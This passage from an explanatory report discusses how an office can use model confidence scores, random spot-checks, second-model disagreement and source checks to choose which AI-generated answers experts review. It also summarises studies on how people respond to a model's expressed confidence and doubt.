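Experts can fix this by also checking a random sample of the confident answers. Checking 10% of the 400 codes released each week adds 40 checks. At five minutes each, these take 3 hours and 20 minutes, on top of the 50 hours for the 600 deferred codes, so the workload rises by about 7%. In four weeks, the experts check 160 released codes and find about 16 errors, which gives an estimated risk of 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 16%.

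The sample can also reveal a new fault. If a fault affects 1% of released codes, it causes about 16 errors in four weeks. The chance that at least one of them is in the sample is

1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 0.81

But even with the sample checked, about 36 of the 40 wrong codes still go out each week, so the office has to act on what it finds by raising the threshold or sending certain types of record to experts regardless of confidence. Records where a mistake would do serious harm should go to experts anyway, because a confidence score only estimates how likely an error is.

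The office should mix the sampled codes with the deferred ones and hide the confidence scores. Otherwise, the experts may check the confident codes less carefully. These figures come from arithmetic rather than a trial, and they assume that experts recognise every error they see.

### How readers respond to expressed confidence

Some systems let readers decide whether to check an answer, based on its wording or a label. A model's ordinary explanations are a poor basis for that decision. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' token probabilities. The explanations therefore did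 not convey useful information that the probabilities contained.

Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Explicit wording such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's token probability, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so they could suspect an error without being able to correct it. A domain expert may be able to do both, but the study did not test this.

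Small differences in wording can strongly affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% with "I'm sure it's". Small models' stated confidence is usually high even when their answers are wrong, so putting it into words could encourage people to rely on those wrong answers.

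Expressions of doubt can make people more careful even when they don't identify the wrong answers. For Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But*, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four. In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", placed at random:

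| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without expressions of doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt on half of its answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

In the group where the AI sometimes expressed doubt in the first person, people answered 52.0% of questions correctly when the AI was wrong and expressed doubt, and 43.6% when it was wrong and did not. When the AI was right, doubt lowered their accuracy only from 92.2% to 89.2%. But people without the AI still did much better on the questions it got wrong, answering 64.7% correctly. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

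Newer studies suggest that confidence labels may have less effect. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. One wrong answer gave the starting dose of a blood-pressure medicine as 500 mg instead of 100 mg. On a five-point scale, participants gave answers labelled high-confidence an average accuracy rating of 3.77, compared with 3.62 for answers labelled low-confidence. The effect may be small partly because participants only rated a screenshot and had no decision to make.

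People also disagreed about what confidence meant. In interviews with eight users, one took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. In the experiment, after Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer was right, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among those who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. A system that is often confidently wrong may lose its users' trust faster.

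People may not notice when a model's tone is generally tentative. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice, participants tended to rate the chatbot as confident whether its phrasing was confident or tentative. More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily help either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini. Colouring the uncertain words made people agree with the model more often, and showing a score for each reasoning step made them check outside sources less. None of the displays reliably improved their accuracy.

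These participants were mostly members of the public. The closest evidence on experts concerns citations rather than stated confidence. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 dermatology physicians answered questions before and after seeing answers from a system based on Llama 4 Scout, an open model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the system was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the system, and in only 8 of 23 where one did.

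The researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been more plausible for other reasons. The numbers are small too. Still, the physicians had committed to an answer before seeing the system's, and most of them gave up a right answer when the evidence for a wrong one looked good.

### Checks that don't rely on stated confidence

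An office can also choose which answers an expert checks by comparing a model's answer with other answers or with a source. Repeated sampling needs only the model itself, but a model can repeat its mistakes. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, averaging the agreement among samples with stated confidence did not reliably improve on stated confidence alone. The AUROC rose by 0.017 for DeepSeek Flash and fell by 0.011 for Claude Sonnet 5, and both changes could be due to chance. These models are stronger than the ones Shen tested, so the result may differ for a small model whose stated confidence is nearly useless.

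Experts can also check the records where two models disagree, since a second model may make different mistakes. Suppose the billing office runs another model that also gets 200 of the 1,000 codes wrong. It repeats 80 of the first model's wrong codes, gets the other 120 right, and makes 120 new errors on other records. The models then disagree on 240 records. If experts check those and the office releases the other 760, the 80 shared errors remain, a risk of 10.5%. That is nearly as low as with the 90% confidence threshold, and experts check 240 records instead of 600. The advantage shrinks if the models share more errors, so the office has to measure the overlap on marked records.

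The reference model is an obvious choice for the second model, but running it on every record removes much of the saving from using a smaller one. If the organisation switched to the smaller model to keep its data on site, it can't send the records to a hosted model. It could use the reference model on a sample of confident answers, or on records without sensitive data.

A model that checks claims against a source can also raise many false alarms. Meyer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 compare DeepSeek's 100 biographical claims with Wikipedia. Sonnet marked 20 as contradicted, but the researchers found that only five were. They inspected only those 20, so their review doesn't show how many errors Sonnet missed.

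Having experts judge the sources is more dependable but takes more of their time. On 192 of the questions used by Chanda and colleagues, at least two of three physicians judged whether any citation supported the system's answer. The system was right on 92.9% of the questions with support and 65.8% of those without. Sending experts only the questions without support would have caught about 13 of the system's 24 errors. The other 11 had a citation that most of the physicians found supportive. Sorting the questions this way also required someone to read the citations for all 192.
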